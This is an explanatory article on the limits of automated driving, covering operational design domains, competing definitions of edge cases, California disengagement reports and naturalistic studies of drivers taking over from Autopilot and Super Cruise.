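# Edge cases of automated driving: what driver takeovers reveal about the limits of the operational design domain

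## What counts as leaving an operational design domain

Driving automation means hardware and software that steers a vehicle, controls its speed or does all the driving for sustained periods. Nearly every such feature has limits. It may work on motorways but not in towns, or in daylight but not in snow. A feature's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. When the automation cannot handle a situation, a human driver often has to take over, and researchers collect these takeovers to learn a system's limits. The difficult and often rare situations they find this way are called edge cases.

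A disengagement occurs when the automation stops controlling the vehicle, whether the driver or the system ended that control. A takeover occurs when a human resumes control from active automation. Some takeovers follow a takeover request, a signal from the system that the driver must resume control; those without a request are driver-initiated. A disengagement, takeover or takeover request does not by itself mean that the vehicle had left its operational design domain (ODD). Drivers also take over because they want to park or because they are nervous, and the records of these takeovers often look much the same as those of takeovers prompted by an ODD exit.

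### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. It defines six levels, which differ in the human's role. At Level 0 the human does everything. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance to the car ahead, is a familiar example. A Level 2 feature both steers and controls speed. At Levels 1 and 2 the person behind the wheel is still the driver, who watches the road and the feature and corrects the feature when necessary. SAE International calls this supervising and gives the example of a driver who notices that the cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes.

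At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within its ODD. The person does not have to supervise but must be ready to respond to a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request. A Level 4 system does not need that person, because it can bring the vehicle to a stable stop on its own. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

Strictly, "automated driving system" refers only to Levels 3 to 5, and SAE International calls Level 1 and 2 features "driver support". The distinction matters because much of the evidence on takeovers comes from Level 1 and 2 cars that ordinary people own, where drivers are expected to take over when needed. A driver who brakes in a curve may have found a limit of the cruise control, but the takeover is routine. A takeover that follows a Level 3 request provides different information because the system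 has detected a reason to hand over.

SAE International assigns levels by what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a prototype with a Level 4 system remains Level 4 even while a safety driver (a trained employee who supervises the system and takes over when needed) sits at the wheel. Test fleets can therefore supply evidence about automated driving systems in the strict sense, although their safety drivers do much the same work as owners of Level 2 cars.

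### What an ODD contains

SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One of its examples is an automated truck that may drive only by day, and only on prescribed roads between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away. The feature operates as designed only when every variable meets the design criteria, so a vehicle is outside its ODD if even one is out of range.

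ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, provides a common list of variables for describing an operational design domain, arranged in three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place: road types, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions and temporary structures. A traffic light is scenery, although it changes. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

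*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) uses a toy feature that may drive only on motorways, only where pedestrians are prohibited, and only up to 60 km/h. The short sample table combines these three conditions with invented entries for lane lines, rain and light to show how the groups fit together.

| ISO 34503 group | Variable | Sample ODD for a motorway feature |
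|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Motorway |
| Scenery | Lane lines | Clearly visible |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | None, or up to 2.5 mm per hour |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | No pedestrians |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Up to 60 km/h |

Shakeri treats each such entry as a statement that is true or false at a given time and place. The car is inside the specified ODD when every statement is true. This is also why the rain entry includes a number. Two engineers could disagree about what counts as "light rain", and ISO 34503 calls for objective boundaries. They could also disagree about what counts as "clearly visible".

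SAE International does not necessarily count a passing change in conditions as an "ODD exit", because the system determines when a change calls for a fallback. It gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. The lines fade for a short stretch, and the feature continues by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. They later fade for longer, and the feature issues a request to intervene. The car was outside the written ODD both times, so two analysts with the same recording could count different numbers of exits if one checked the road against the written conditions and the other looked for requests.

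### The declared boundary and the actual one

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is designed for, but people also use the term for the conditions it can handle. ISO 34503 uses both senses. Its introduction describes the ODD as the conditions in which a system "can perform" the driving task safely, while a later clause describes it as the conditions in which the system "is designed to operate safely". The declared boundary is the edge of the ODD as the manufacturer has written it down, and the actual boundary is the edge of the conditions the system handles safely. The two can differ, so a road situation can be inside one and outside the other.

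| | The system handles it safely | The system does not handle it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the declared ODD | A dry motorway in daylight, with clear lane lines and traffic at 50 km/h | Unannounced roadworks close the lane, and the system cannot find a way around them |
| Outside the declared ODD | Lane lines fade for a short stretch, and the system bridges the gap by following the car ahead | Lane lines stay hidden for a long stretch, and the system can no longer hold its lane |

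The roadworks are the difficult case because the sample ODD doesn't mention them. All six statements can be true while the car is heading for a row of cones. SAE International gives a similar example, in which a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced construction within its ODD and needs a remote human to give it a new path. Longer lists of conditions would help, but ISO 34503 states that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that occurs where the vehicle drives.

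A manufacturer may declare an operational design domain much narrower than the conditions its system can handle. This is less dangerous than declaring one too broad, and probably common. SAE International notes that the reasons may be commercial, such as revenue potential or risk management. A takeover just outside such a domain would reveal little about the technology.

The actual boundary is also imprecise, because "safely" presupposes a tolerable level of risk, which somebody has to choose. The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a criterion derived from traffic statistics, one accident per so many kilometres; a stricter figure would shrink the region that counts as safe. Practitioners seem to want a more gradual boundary. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, most of them at suppliers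 and car makers. All accepted SAE International's definition of the ODD but complained that there is no standard format for writing one. A majority also wanted a description of the zone beyond the ODD where performance is degraded but still safe.

Shakeri points out that an ODD changes whenever the sensors or the system design change. Takeovers from before a software update may therefore reflect an outdated boundary, and pooling them with later ones makes the old and new boundaries hard to tell apart.

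Drivers may take over in any of the table's four cells, but only the right-hand column lies beyond the actual boundary, so what a takeover can reveal depends on the cell it happened in. In some situations in that column, the driver intervenes too late or not at all. A collection built only from successful interventions will not contain these missed takeovers.

### Known and unknown bounds

Researchers in injury prevention draw a related distinction between the known and unknown bounds of an ODD. Engineers and policymakers set the known bounds deliberately, such as a map area the vehicle may not leave or weather in which it may not drive. The unknown bounds come from assumptions the designers made, perhaps without noticing, about how people would use the system and what it would encounter.

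The airbag is the clearest example of an undeclared limit. Its designers assumed an occupant the size of an adult man, sitting upright. Children and shorter women died in front seats because the airbag did not suit them, yet no one had specified that it was only for adult men. Anti-lock brakes exposed an assumption about behaviour when drivers who knew the brakes well chose to drive in more dangerous conditions.

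Known bounds correspond fairly closely to the declared boundary. Unknown bounds are the part of the actual boundary that nobody has written down because nobody thought to ask about it. They exclude limits that engineers may already know, such as a camera struggling in fog. The interviews by Heyn and colleagues are a little worrying here, because practitioners reported that their industry does not always communicate assumptions about operating conditions as assumptions. Takeovers are therefore attractive evidence, since a driver can brake at an odd junction without knowing which assumption has failed.

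### Competing meanings of "edge case"

Authors use the term "edge case" for several different things, although it ought to name whatever lies at these boundaries. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) defines an edge case as a situation in which human drivers disengage the system because its operational boundaries have been exceeded. Researchers can look for such events, as Nordhoff and De Winter did by interviewing 103 Tesla users. The definition covers common situations as well as rare ones, but its wording excludes takeovers for convenience and all missed takeovers. A driver who is looking at a phone and hits the cones has therefore not met an edge case, although a driver who brakes for them on the same road with the same software has. The definition is also hard to apply, because someone must establish why the driver acted.

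In everyday industry use, an edge case is a rare or unusual situation. Rarity can be counted, and it draws attention to events that ordinary testing will miss. But it doesn't measure difficulty, since a car may pass a circus elephant without trouble and fail at an ordinary stop sign. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, objects that companies use the term to dismiss embarrassing incidents, when a rare event with severe consequences can matter more than a frequent harmless one. There are also so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk may be large even if each is unlikely.

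Koopman would instead define edge cases by the system's experience, as things missing from its training data or under-represented there. A heavy parka in summer qualifies, and so does a new combination of ordinary things. A car should respond differently to a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign than to a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole, though person, pole and sign are each familiar. This definition explains well why an automated car can fail in a commonplace scene. It is harder to apply from outside, because few people can inspect a company's training data. Koopman also holds that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, which seems too strong. He cites reports of a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. If a system still fails after plenty of relevant training, missing data is no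 longer a good explanation.

DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a German and American specification of testing terms, defines an edge case as a scenario in which the extreme values or mere presence of some parameter challenge the system's capabilities. Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*, record a discussion of this and other definitions at a European workshop. Participants discussed whether an edge case belongs to a single system or can be a danger for many, since conditions that cause problems for lidar (which measures distance with laser light) may not cause problems for radar. They also observed that an edge case need not be dangerous. A car that stops and does not move on has failed at its task without necessarily endangering anyone.

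ISO 21448 offers the most exact vocabulary. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from systems that behave hazardously even though nothing is broken. A functional insufficiency is the underlying weakness, either in the specification (nobody required the system to recognise cones) or in performance (it recognises them too late). A triggering condition is the road circumstance that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour. For example, low sun might be the triggering condition for a camera that handles glare badly.

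The standard gives an example of a Level 2 motorway feature with a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if one triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and another triggering condition stops the camera from detecting the inattention. An attentive driver who corrects the path in time prevents the harm, so a successful takeover can still be evidence of hazardous behaviour by the car.

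If "edge case" means "triggering condition", it need not be rare. Low sun is an everyday event and still counts, as does foreseeable misuse. The standard applies to Levels 1 to 5, but it excludes cyberattacks and leaves faults such as a broken sensor to ISO 26262. A car that halts harmlessly and will not move may also fall outside its scope, because a triggering condition has to contribute to a hazard. For research on takeovers, the most useful definition is somewhat looser. Under it, an edge case is a situation, often a rare one, at or beyond the limits of what the system can handle, regardless of whether a driver intervened or the declared ODD included the situation.

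### Why a driver takes over

An analyst has to know why a driver resumed control to tell whether the takeover reveals an edge case in this sense. Drivers resume control for five broad reasons.

1. The conditions lie outside the declared ODD. The motorway ends, or the rain passes the stated limit.
2. The system fails inside its declared ODD. A component may have broken, which SAE International calls a system failure. Or everything may be working and the design is not good enough, which is a functional insufficiency.
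3. The driver is cautious and acts before anything has gone wrong, because the feature might not manage what is coming.
4. The driver prefers to drive, or the trip requires it. Among the reasons that Nordhoff and De Winter collected are enjoyment of manual driving, journeys too short to bother with automation, and the need to park.
5. The takeover is an accident. A knee knocks the steering wheel, or a foot brushes the brake.

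Only a takeover caused by a failure inside the ODD points directly to a gap between the declared and the actual boundary. A takeover made because the car is leaving the declared ODD confirms that it reached the declared boundary, but the system might have coped for another ten kilometres. Takeovers made by preference or by accident carry no information about the boundary, and an analyst who counts them as edge cases will infer limits that don't exist.

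Takeovers made out of caution are the hardest to classify, because braking removes the chance to find out whether the driver was right about the danger. If a driver brakes a hundred metres before a row of cones, the brake signal is the same whether the ODD excluded roadworks, the feature had already begun to steer towards the cones, the driver did not trust the feature, or the driver was planning to leave at a nearby exit anyway.

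## Reports from test fleets with safety drivers

A brake signal does not show why a driver braked, so an analyst needs an account of the reason. From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to provide one for every disengagement. Most of these accounts concern safety drivers, who have little reason to take over for the pleasure of driving. This removes some of the noise found in data from ordinary owners. But companies tell safety drivers to step in early, often before anyone can see whether the system would have coped.

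### What companies had to report

The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted the end of automated driving as a disengagement only if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. This definition is narrower than the general meaning of the word, since it did not count a safety driver switching the system off to park at the depot.

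The word "required" left each company to judge, for example, whether safety required a driver to brake for a cyclist the system had already detected. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, was also inconsistent about this. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the legal text.

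For each disengagement, the company stated what type of road the vehicle was on, whether it could operate without a driver and whether a driver was present. It also stated whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended the automated driving. It described the cause in plain language, including whether weather, road surface, traffic or construction had contributed. Separately, it reported how many miles each vehicle had driven in automated mode each month. The reports had no field for the declared ODD or for whether the vehicle was inside it.

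The reports covered only tests of systems at Level 3 and above on California's public roads. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. They also left out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to move from testing to regular service. Once a company moved a service to a deployment permit, that service's miles and disengagements no longer appeared in the reports.

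According to that release, test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives a total of about 4.5 million miles for the year before, of which 3.9 million were with a safety driver. The 2025 figures are the last for a full year because the state abolished disengagement reporting in April 2026.

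### What the reports for 2022 and 2023 contain

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), from the US Department of Transportation, covers 8,216 reports for 2022 and 6,562 for 2023. Human drivers initiated 89% of the disengagements in 2022 and 84% in 2023, and the system initiated the rest. Many of the drivers disengaged as a precaution, because they had instructions to do so whenever they were in doubt.

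Companies reused descriptions heavily, with only 238 distinct ones in 2022 and 304 in 2023, about 4% of the number of reports. Safety drivers wrote them from prompts their employers supplied, and some employers changed the prompts between the two years. A typical report is therefore closer to a category chosen from a list than to a driver's own account of the event.

Khan and colleagues read every distinct description and sorted the causes into seven categories. Six correspond to tasks an automated driving system must perform: locate the vehicle (localisation), detect what is around it (perception), predict what others will do (prediction), choose a path (planning), follow it (control) and detect its own faults (system). The seventh covers causes outside the system. The column for both years leaves out the few reports with an unknown cause.

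| Category | Example | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Misjudging where another road user will go | 19% | 30% | 24% |
| Planning | Failing to give way | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| System | Hardware or software trouble | 11% | 24% | 17% |
| Perception | Detecting an object inaccurately | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| Control | Not keeping to the lane | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| Localisation | A map that does not match the road | 11% | 6% | 9% |
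| Outside the system | Another driver's illegal manoeuvre | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Prediction appears to be the main weakness of automated vehicles in the table almost entirely because of one company's reports. Apple submitted 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Prediction problems made up 25% of Apple's reports in the first year and 60% in the second. Over the two years, Apple accounted for roughly 3,400 of the about 3,500 prediction reports from all companies.

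Apple's reports also account for most of the swing between the years. Planning problems fell from 32% of its reports to 8%, while prediction problems rose sharply. Apple seems more likely to have changed how it described similar events than to have greatly improved its planning software in twelve months while its prediction software got much worse, though the reports are not enough to settle the question. Zoox reported only four disengagements in 2023, too few to draw conclusions from the 50% that were prediction problems.

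Counting each distinct description once, however often a company used it, does not solve the problem. Bosch began reporting in 2023 and supplied 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions. Most of Bosch's descriptions were about control, so control became the largest category by that count, at 28%. Neither method represents automated vehicles in general.

The reports are more useful as a source of individual cases. Khan and colleagues identified 12 kinds of driving scenario from the few detailed narratives of 2022. In one, a bus merged in front of the test vehicle; in others, a truck turned across several lanes or construction blocked the lane. Someone collecting edge cases could turn any of these scenarios into a test, but most reports contain too little detail to determine how often they happen.

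The rule listed weather among the things to describe, but Khan and colleagues found that the descriptions from 2022 and 2023 did not clearly indicate it as a factor. The companies may have tested mostly in fine weather. They may also have left the weather out, writing that the system detected an object inaccurately when heavy rain was the reason. Such omissions make the reports much less useful for locating the boundary of an ODD, because manufacturers define that boundary by conditions such as heavy rain, not by errors such as inaccurate detection.

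Khan and colleagues also tried to automate the sorting. They gave Gemini Pro, a Google language model, the hand-sorted examples from 2022 that most resembled each description from 2023. The model's category matched the human analysts' for 95% of all reports, but for at most 78% of distinct descriptions. It did well on phrases that companies repeated hundreds of times but less well on unusual ones, which are more useful for studying edge cases. Classifiers also cannot recover conditions, such as rain, that a report omits.

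### Why the ODD hardly appears

These reports rarely attribute a takeover to the vehicle reaching the limits of its ODD, though one might expect this to be common if takeovers reveal those limits. Khan and colleagues found an "ODD issue" in 9 of the 8,151 reports from 2022 with a known cause, and they placed all nine in their control category.

In an earlier analysis of the 2021 reports, summarised by Khan and colleagues, researchers classified more than 2,500 disengagements. They attributed 69% to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults, while 9% had no clear cause. In the remaining 8%, a similarly small share, the system had disengaged correctly and automatically, without any hazard.

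The researchers then sorted the output insufficiencies, which are wrong results that a weak component passes on to the rest of the system, such as a missed pedestrian or a badly predicted path. Half of these concerned the system's model of its surroundings, 43% its motion plan, 6% traffic rules and 1% the ODD. The researchers also found a similar distribution in more than ten hours of public road-test video.

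As far as companies' descriptions allow anyone to tell, the 1% in the ODD category covers errors by the component that checks whether conditions are suitable, such as classifying the weather, the road or the traffic wrongly. It does not measure how often vehicles reached the edge of their ODD. If the component detects heavy rain and the system hands over in good time, there is no error to count, and the event would presumably be among the 8% of correct disengagements.

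The other 99% may still contain plenty of evidence about the actual boundary of the operational design domain. If fog hides a parked van and the safety driver brakes, an engineer deciding which component to repair will call this a perception problem, while someone who wants to know where the vehicle can drive safely will call it a fog problem. Both are right, but the published categories mostly classify takeovers by component, as the engineer would.

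The older study by Boggs and colleagues is a partial exception. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, it covered reports from September 2014 to November 2018, when test vehicles drove 3,669,472 miles and disengaged 159,840 times, or once every 23 miles. The category for the environment and other road users, which included weather, poor lane markings, construction and debris, accounted for 12% of the disengagements they analysed. Planning accounted for 35%, software and hardware for 26%, perception for 21% and control for 7%. Human drivers initiated three quarters of the analysed disengagements.

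These percentages describe only 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of the total. About 147,000 of the discarded reports came from two companies that had described every human-initiated disengagement as "operator takeover". Boggs and colleagues also removed planned tests, events in parking facilities, events whose cause or initiator nobody could determine, and disengagements that happened because the vehicle was outside its ODD.

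Removing those events makes sense for studying why systems fail where they are supposed to work, but it is unhelpful for finding where the boundary lies. For example, two companies' vehicles might each fail ten times in heavy rain and ten times on dry roads, while only one company includes heavy rain in its declared ODD. After the removal, that company would have twenty failures, half of them in rain, and the other would have ten, all on dry roads. The remaining data would include rain failures for only one company, even though both companies' vehicles performed equally badly in rain.

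Boggs and colleagues had already excluded some of the most relevant cases, and the number excluded depended on what each company chose to declare. The 12% for environment and other road users is therefore not an estimate of how often difficult conditions cause automated driving to fail. The remaining data also can't show that a declared ODD was too narrow, because they include no drives just beyond it.

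Safety drivers also intervene during remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle controls it over a data connection. Hans and Adamy (2025) studied such interventions. In these cases the safety driver is correcting another human, who may have made a mistake or received the picture too late. Neither cause would reveal anything about an automated system's ODD, so a fleet that uses both automated and remote driving needs to record which one was active before each intervention.

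### The dispute over miles per disengagement

Journalists and campaigners have generally used the reports to compute one number, the miles a company drove divided by its disengagements. In Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the campaign group calculated it for 2025:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
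| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog concluded that Nuro's technology was unproven and that its partner Uber should not deploy it. The group claimed in its headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles without human intervention", which treats an average as a maximum. If disengagements happened independently at a constant rate of one per 646 miles, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

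Chance also matters when the counts are small. On the same assumptions, Zoox's 20 disengagements are compatible with a true figure of anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Even this wide range does not come near Waymo's figure, let alone Nuro's, so if the comparison is misleading, the reason must be something other than chance.

There is still a good case for publishing such data. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, point out that companies usually keep reliability data to themselves and that universities often lack comparable testing facilities. California's reports let outsiders study failures on real roads. For example, Min and colleagues treated each disengagement as a failure and modelled how such events recur.

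Zheng and colleagues give a standard model for recurrent events of this kind:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · exp(xᵢ′β)

Here λᵢ(t) is the rate at which vehicle *i* disengages at time *t*, and λ₀(t) is a baseline rate shared by all vehicles, which may change as the technology matures. xᵢ contains known facts about the vehicle, such as which company operates it, and β measures how strongly each fact raises or lowers the rate. A coefficient of 0.7 would roughly double the rate. The model can estimate how much more often one company's vehicles disengage than another's, but it can't separate the quality of a company's system from the difficulty of its routes unless the data describe the routes.

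The California DMV published the reports to give the public insight into each company's testing, and stated that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Critics had complained for years that companies were counting different things. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" for this reason. Khan and colleagues give the example of Waymo, which simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over and disregards disengagements where the result is harmless. A company that reports every cautious takeover will look worse even if its vehicles drive identically.

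Routes can distort the ratio just as badly. In an invented example, system A disengages once every 1,000 miles in the city and system B once every 500. On motorways, A disengages once every 20,000 miles and B once every 10,000. A goes twice as far between disengagements on both kinds of road, but if A is tested mainly in the city and B mainly on motorways, B can still have the better overall ratio.

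| System | City miles | City disengagements | Motorway miles | Motorway disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 80 | 20,000 | 1 | 1,235 |
| B | 10,000 | 20 | 90,000 | 9 | 3,448 |

B's score is almost three times as good as A's, although its system is worse. If both companies had split their driving equally between city and motorway, A would have had half as many disengagements as B. Comparing city driving and motorway driving separately would solve the problem, but California's data did not allow it. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement, but mileage only as a monthly total for each vehicle. City streets accounted for about 60% of the disengagements with a recorded location in 2022 and only 24% in 2023, and the reports do not show how much of that change came from where the vehicles drove.

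The same problem affects comparisons of one company across years. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020. In 2025 the figure was 19,234, about a third lower. A change in testing is a more likely explanation than a worse system. Driving under deployment permits is exempt from the reports, so a company that puts its best-understood routes into regular service may be left testing new vehicles and unfamiliar places.

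Nuro's decline from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025 could have a similar explanation, or the system may have performed worse. The drop is steep enough to justify asking the company what happened, but it is a poor basis for ranking Nuro against Zoox. Publishing miles per disengagement is also risky because a company could improve its figure by encouraging safety drivers to wait a little longer before intervening.

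### What replaced disengagement reports

The companies collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, arguing that many disengagements are discretionary or routine and have little to do with safety. California DMV agreed in its reasons for the new regulations, which removed the requirement to report disengagements altogether. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting under the new system.

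California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the regulations, still requires companies to report some takeovers. A company must report a takeover if the test driver stepped in because a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, kept the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The regulations call this a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The requirement applies whatever a simulation predicts about the outcome, which removes one old difference between companies. Earlier reports gave the location only as, for example, a "street", but each report now includes the time and the coordinates, accurate to about ten metres, so a researcher can look up the junction.

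These changes are improvements for anyone studying system failures, but their value for studying the boundary of an ODD is more doubtful. The regulations mention ODD exits and system failures as separate reasons for a fallback, so a takeover made only because the vehicle was leaving its ODD does not appear to be reportable. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has nine codes for causes, including weather, construction and the actions of other road users, but none for leaving the ODD. The department can ask a company about a particular ODD exit, but it will not routinely receive a count of them.

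Functional insufficiencies are harder to classify. A vehicle may steer towards a row of cones even though every component works as designed. On a strict reading, this is not a "malfunction", because nothing has broken. On a broader reading, it could be one, because the definition includes degraded performance and construction has its own code. If companies choose the strict reading, the new reports will omit takeovers prompted by such failures inside the declared ODD, which are the most informative, along with the uninformative ones.

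Reports of hard braking may fill part of the gap, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion about why a driver acted. On roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, a company must report any occasion when the automated system brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). The company must also give the type of object that triggered the braking, and one option is "no recognized object". A cluster of such entries at one junction would be worth investigating even if no safety driver touched the controls there.

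The new rules also require manufacturers of Level 3 vehicles in regular use to report quarterly on takeovers that follow a system failure, which brings ordinary drivers into California's data for the first time. For privately owned cars, however, the manufacturer may omit the date, time and location. If it does, researchers will be able to learn that construction contributed to an owner's takeover, but not where the roadworks were.

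## Vehicle recordings of ordinary drivers taking over

The California reports gave a reason for each disengagement but little detail about the road. Recordings from ordinary people's cars capture the road, the traffic and the driver's movements in detail, but they don't include the driver's reason for acting. These drivers also have no employer telling them to intervene whenever they are in doubt.

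### How a naturalistic driving study works

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers record people on their own journeys without choosing the route or staging events. Participants drive their own cars or borrow one for a few weeks. Cameras film the road and often the driver's face and hands, and a GPS receiver logs the car's position. Another device reads the vehicle bus, the network that carries messages between the car's computers. These messages include the speed, steering angle and pedal positions, and in many cars the status of the automation.

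A program then searches the bus data for moments when the status changes from on to off. The search needs extra rules because a status signal can flicker and drivers sometimes switch the system straight back on. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, counted a takeover only if at least 10 seconds of automated driving came before it and 10 seconds of manual driving came after. This rule removes the flicker, but it also excludes a takeover in which the driver brakes for a cyclist and re-engages the system six seconds later. Two studies using different rules could therefore report different numbers of takeovers for the same journeys.

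Researchers cannot read the status of the automation from the data bus in some cars. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024) is a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study of how people used Level 2 features in 47 mass-market vehicles. According to Safe-D's project page of the same name, the team developed a method that used both software and people to infer the status from video of the instrument panel.

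Dangerous events are rare in such data because nobody stages them. For an earlier Virginia Tech project, Russell, Blanco and colleagues lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each (*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 2018). The participants drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with automated steering and speed control both active. They had 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, none associated with a request to intervene. Russell and colleagues found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and the use of the features, but 71 events are too few to rule out a moderate one.

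People also tend to experiment with borrowed cars. Russell and colleagues describe six cases in which participants explored the limits of the automated steering. A takeover that ends such an experiment may show quite well where a limit lies, but it gives little evidence of how often drivers meet that limit on an ordinary commute.

Manufacturers can collect data on far more miles by having customers' cars transmit it. General Motors followed 2,642 Cadillacs with Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 feature, for 14 months and 24 million miles, mainly to learn how often, when and where customers used it. Academic studies are much smaller, but their video lets researchers see the scene around each takeover.

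### Autopilot and Super Cruise

Much of the early evidence comes from the Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which by 2023 had recorded more than 750,000 miles of driving in cars with Level 2 features. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) used its data to study takeovers initiated by Tesla drivers in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*. Citing this and later MIT work, Yang and colleagues note that takeovers initiated by drivers are much more common than those initiated by the system, and normally less critical.

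The MIT group then examined where drivers were looking. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) uses data from 290 non-critical takeovers and reports longer glances away from the road while Autopilot was active. For *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), the group followed 16 Tesla owners from switching Autopilot on to taking over. Hands-free driving increased by 32% immediately after they engaged it, and they looked down and at the central screen more often. This makes a stretch of road without takeovers harder to interpret, because the system may handle it well or drivers may not have noticed that it was performing poorly.

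In 2021, Gershon and colleagues analysed thousands of transfers of control and sorted them by the kind of decision involved. Strategic decisions concern the route, such as leaving at an exit. Manoeuvre decisions concern actions such as changing lanes, and control decisions concern moment-to-moment steering and speed. Only control decisions are likely to reveal a weakness in the system's driving. Dalgaard (2021), in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, reports that Gershon was surprised by how often drivers took over from Super Cruise.

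MIT researchers also studied what happened when Super Cruise itself gave up control. They lent a Cadillac CT6 to 14 Boston-area drivers for a month each and found 265 such events in 5,514 miles of driving with the feature, or about one every 21 miles. Drivers with their hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds on average to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. They also looked at the road less after the request to take over, because many looked at the instrument panel instead, and their attention to the road took about six seconds to begin recovering.

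These events should be especially good evidence about the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD), since the system had detected a reason to hand over, but the coded road features did not capture the cause of most requests. Of the requests, 75% happened in daylight and 91% on dry roads. Ramps accounted for 3%, and construction zones and tunnels together for 3.4%. Some of the other causes may have been badly painted lane lines, for example. The study's definition covered changes in the ODD, component failures and driver behaviour such as accelerating more than the cruise control could handle.

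Yang and colleagues tried to infer more from the way the car moved after a takeover. They took 214 takeovers from eight Super Cruise drivers and 525 from eight Autopilot drivers, all of them men. For each takeover they measured speed, acceleration and steering over the next ten seconds. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar takeovers until a few groups remained. (The Autopilot groups add up to 524.)

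| Group | Movement after the takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Little change, at motorway speed | 143 | 324 |
| Braking | Strong slowing from a similar or somewhat lower speed | 52 | 119 |
| Accelerating | Speeding up from slow traffic | 12 | 42 |
| Evasive manoeuvre | Slowing and steering in slow traffic | 7 | 25 |
| Right swerve | Sharp steering to the right at low speed | 0 | 14 |

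Nearly two thirds of the takeovers were "normal", and many of the others had a routine explanation. In about half of the braking takeovers from Autopilot, the car reached a motorway exit or a minor road within a minute. It took 15 seconds on average, compared with 22 seconds for normal takeovers. Hard braking can look like an emergency in the vehicle data when the driver is only slowing for a ramp.

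The accelerating group is more informative about the systems. Before these takeovers, Super Cruise had slowed the car by an average of 11.5 miles per hour while approaching the vehicle ahead. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers did not want so much braking. If so, the system had reached the limit of the drivers' comfort or patience, but it may have been perfectly safe. The researchers also interpret large steering movements before some Autopilot takeovers as a sign that drivers believed they could steer better. This is plausible, but steering angles are weak evidence of what drivers believed.

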